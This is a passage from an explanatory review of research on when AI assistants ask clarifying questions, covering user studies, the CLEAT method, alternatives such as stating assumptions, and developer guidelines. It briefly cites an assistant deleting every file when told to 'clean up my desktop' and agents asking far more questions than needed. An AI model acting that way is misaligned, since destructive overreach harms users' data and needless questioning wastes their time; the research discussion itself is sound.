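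M R and colleagues also tested the assistant with 76 real people. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. An image model then generated a picture from the assistant's description.

| Average per picture | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
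| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The gain in similarity is how much closer the final picture was to the photograph than a picture made from the participant's first prompt. Both gains were small on a scale where identical pictures score 1, but the trained assistant's was reliably larger. This is better evidence than the simulation because people wrote their own requests and decided how much effort to put in.

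The study shows that training improved the assistant's questions, but not that the assistant learned when to ask, because it asked a question every turn until the participant stopped or reached the limit. Participants also had the photograph in front of them, so every question about it had a definite answer. But someone planning a holiday may not know whether they prefer a slow pace until they see a plan.

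Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, trained a model to decide whether to ask at all. They give the example of an agent choosing between two flights by the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help to choose a flight. Asking when they need to arrive would. The researchers therefore define

value of a question = average result after asking it − average result if the agent proceeds on its own.

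To measure this during training, the researchers ran the agent several times from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden user goal. In some runs the system first asked a particular question. In the others the agent continued without it, but could still ask its own questions. A small network learned to predict the difference in results between the two kinds of run. In use, the system asks a question only if the network predicts a positive difference.

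This definition accounts for whether the agent can use the answer. In a travel task, the simulated user answered that they wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained agent copied this into a malformed search, while the trained agent chose a suitable itinerary, so the same answer was worth more to the trained agent.

On IN3, a benchmark with both vague and complete instructions, CLEAT asked a question before answering 85.6% of the vague ones. Across all the instructions, it correctly chose whether to ask or proceed 83.95% of the time. The same model without CLEAT's training scored 65.74%, and the best competing method scored 77.47%.

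An agent can recognise that a request is missing something and still fail to find out what it is. CLEAT recovered 67.58% of the missing details on IN3, weighted by importance, through its questions. On AskMind, another set of requests with missing information, it resolved every missing point in only 34.87% of tasks.

A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took the place of real users and judged the results in both training and testing. The agent may therefore have learned partly what suits that model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet shown that CLEAT works with real people. CLEAT also applies no penalty for asking questions unless a benchmark sets one, so its decisions don't necessarily reflect the two minutes a user might take to answer.

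### Alternatives to asking

An assistant can state its assumption and carry on. Suppose the user takes half a minute to read the assumption, and a mistake wastes 5 minutes if corrected early instead of 30. At 80% confidence, the user loses 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.5 minutes on average, less than the 2 minutes for a question. But the time saved depends on the user seeing the assumption early and recognising that it is wrong. A note at the end of a report may reveal the mistake only after the work is done.

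Offering several versions works well for short answers. If a company's instructions require formal English and a customer writes in French, the assistant may not know whether the company cares about the language or only the formality. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, suggests that Claude might reply formally in both English and French. Offering every version becomes impractical when a request leaves many details open, since ten details with two options each allow 1,024 versions.

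Sometimes the assistant doesn't need to ask, because its result can let the user choose. Huang and colleagues asked for a program to average a column in a data file, without saying which column. In one run, the untrained agent wrote a program that always used the first column. The trained agent's program let the user select a column by name.

Starting with reversible steps makes a wrong guess easier to correct, but no less likely. An assistant asked to tidy a folder could move old files to another folder before deleting anything. If this reduces the time lost to a mistake from 30 minutes to 5, the assistant needs to be only 60% sure to proceed, instead of 93%. Similarly, a Minecraft agent could cut the birches behind the hill first and leave the oak by the door until last.

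An agent can also look for evidence before it decides what to do. In *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a robot responds to a remark such as "I am thirsty" by looking for a cup or a bottle. If it can't identify a suitable object with enough confidence, it explores the places where one is likely to be. The robot can learn what is available this way, but not whether the person would prefer water or juice.

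### What developers' guidelines recommend

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so a single word could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude's constitution tells it to look for the most plausible interpretation and to ask in "cases of genuine ambiguity". It also says that asking more clarifying questions than necessary in simple agentic tasks makes Claude annoying and less useful.

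The constitution also covers preferences that users might not mention even if asked about their goals, such as keeping a program in its current programming language. An assistant that asks about goals therefore still needs good defaults.

OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025 version) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026, clarifying how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and removing outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). The notes don't list a change to the advice about asking, although they mention other small edits.

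Neither the constitution nor this part of the Model Spec sets a numerical threshold. Anthropic's advice to find the most plausible interpretation is about p in the rule, while OpenAI's desktop example is about how much harm a wrong guess would do. An assistant needs to consider both, because it might be 95% sure that a user wants old files gone and still have good reason to ask before deleting them permanently. These documents describe what the companies want, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as intended.

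### The burden of questions

An assistant that asks about everything can waste more time than it saves. When KnowNo sorted three food items, it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. In M R and colleagues' study, participants answered a median of three questions per picture, although they could have answered 15 and the researchers offered a bonus for good results.

Questions can also get in the way of the task. Huang and colleagues guided an agent's training towards questions that would reveal the most about the user's goal. Its success rate was 3.34 percentage points lower on airline customer service tasks and 2 points lower on telecom tasks than with unguided training. They suggest that the questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task. However, the differences are small relative to the variation between runs.

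Better questions can reduce the burden on users. In a study by M R and colleagues, participants with the trained assistant answered fewer questions and finished about a minute and a half sooner. But each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer, so the average conversation grew from 195 words to 267. The researchers didn't measure how tiring people found the conversations.

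Combining questions can also save time. Suppose a request leaves ten details open, the assistant is 95% sure of each, and each mistake would waste 30 minutes. Guessing all ten would waste 15 minutes on average, and asking ten separate questions would take 20. If the user could answer one message about all ten in 6 minutes, that would be better than either. An assistant that applied the rule to one detail at a time would never send the combined message.

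Since users may stop answering at any point, an assistant should ask its most valuable questions first. M R and colleagues tried to teach this by training an assistant with simulated users who ran out of patience. When tested with equally impatient simulated users, it recovered 65.9% of the missing details, slightly less than the 69.1% recovered by the assistant trained with patient users.

The researchers suspect that real people stop answering questions once they feel they have communicated enough, and keep going while something important is missing. Their simulated users stopped after a random number of answers, however useful the questions were. If the researchers are right, a simulated user that keeps answering while the assistant still needs important information would be a better test of when to ask.
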